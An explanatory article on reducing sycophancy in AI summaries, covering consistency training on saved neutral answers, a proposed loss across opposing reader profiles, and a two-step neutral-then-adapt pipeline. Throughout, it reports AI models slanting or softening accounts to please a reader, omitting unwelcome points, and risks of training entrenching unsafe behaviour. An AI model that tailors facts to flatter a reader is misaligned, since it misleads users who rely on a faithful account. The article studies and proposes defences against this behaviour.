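Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They asked a model a plain question and saved its answer. Then they added a remark from the user favoring a wrong answer, and trained the model to give its saved answer anyway. Another version trains the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to match across the two prompts.

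Both versions reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash about equally well, without making it less accurate on ordinary questions. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, resisted the user's suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after training on its activations. The saved answers come from the model itself, so a developer doesn't have to write new ones when the model or its rules change. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo generally worked less well.

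The method could be extended to readers with opposite views:

1. Ask for an account of the column without a reader profile.
2. Check it for unsupported claims, missing essentials and slant, and discard it if it fails.
3. Make the same request with the supporter's profile and again with the shopkeeper's.
4. Train the model to give the checked account both times.

If y₀ is the checked account, the loss is:

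L = −log π(y₀ | column, supporter) − log π(y₀ | column, shopkeeper)

This follows the general form in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which adds up the loss over every altered version of a prompt. The loss is small only if the model assigns high probability to the same account for both readers.

The check in step 2 is essential because this training spreads whatever is in the saved answer. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only examples where the model had originally behaved safely. The title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) makes the same point. The browser summaries softened partisan articles even without a reader profile, so an unchecked saved answer could teach the model to soften the column for every reader.

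Making the accounts identical would also eliminate useful tailoring. One solution is to vary only the readers' opinions in training and keep their age and expertise the same. Another is to compare the accounts' content instead of their wording. A reward could subtract a multiple of the gap in balance that the paired-reader test measures. The model could then choose different words for the two readers but would lose reward for telling only one of them about the shops. The reward would still need the check for essentials, because two equally slanted accounts have no gap.

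*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) points in its title to another danger, that a model may learn to ignore cues in general without learning which ones matter. The training should therefore include requests where the reader's situation should change the answer, such as a disabled driver asking whether she would have to pay.

Irpan and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer. A column can be described well in many ways, so it is uncertain how well their results would apply to that task.

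### Write first, adapt second

Developers who can't retrain a model can still control what goes into its prompt, so they can split the work into two steps. In the first, the model gets the column and the question, but no profile, stored memories or earlier conversation, and writes a neutral account. In the second, it gets the profile and adapts the account's wording, order, examples and length.

The user's opinions may need to be removed from the question before the first step. If the shopkeeper writes "This nonsense about charging cars will ruin me. What does it say?", the first step should receive only "What does this column say?" But the question should keep any real restriction, such as a request for what the column says about buses. Otherwise, the neutral account may leave out what the user needs.

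Withholding the profile is probably safer than telling the model to ignore it. Asking models to consider first whether they needed personal information brought limited improvement in Wang and colleagues' tests. A warning was the weakest of the three remedies for memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile's effect on inappropriate agreement fell by nearly half when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the user's message. They suggest that assistants may need to exclude profiles from tasks that call for correction or disagreement.

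The second step can bring the slant back because the model now knows who is reading. The model should therefore be given both the column and the neutral account, and a final check should compare the neutral account with the adapted one. If a point is missing, the assistant should restore it, say that it left something out, or have a reason for the omission based on the user's question rather than on whether shopkeepers will like the point.

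No published study seems to have tested this whole sequence on readers with opposing views. The closest evidence comes from Kirstein and colleagues' work on meeting summaries, where extracting the facts before choosing among them appeared to improve fidelity. Writing twice takes more time and money, so an assistant might reserve it for contested subjects and long documents.

Quotations are easier to check than paraphrases because a simple program can confirm that they match the source. They also preserve words such as "may" and "forecasts". But an assistant can still slant its account by choosing which passages to quote, so when it quotes a claim, it should also quote the claim's qualification.

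Quotations could also improve the ratings that developers train on. The developer could show raters, beside each account, the most important sentences from the source that the account doesn't cover. The supporter might still prefer the version without the shops, but would know what was missing before rating it.
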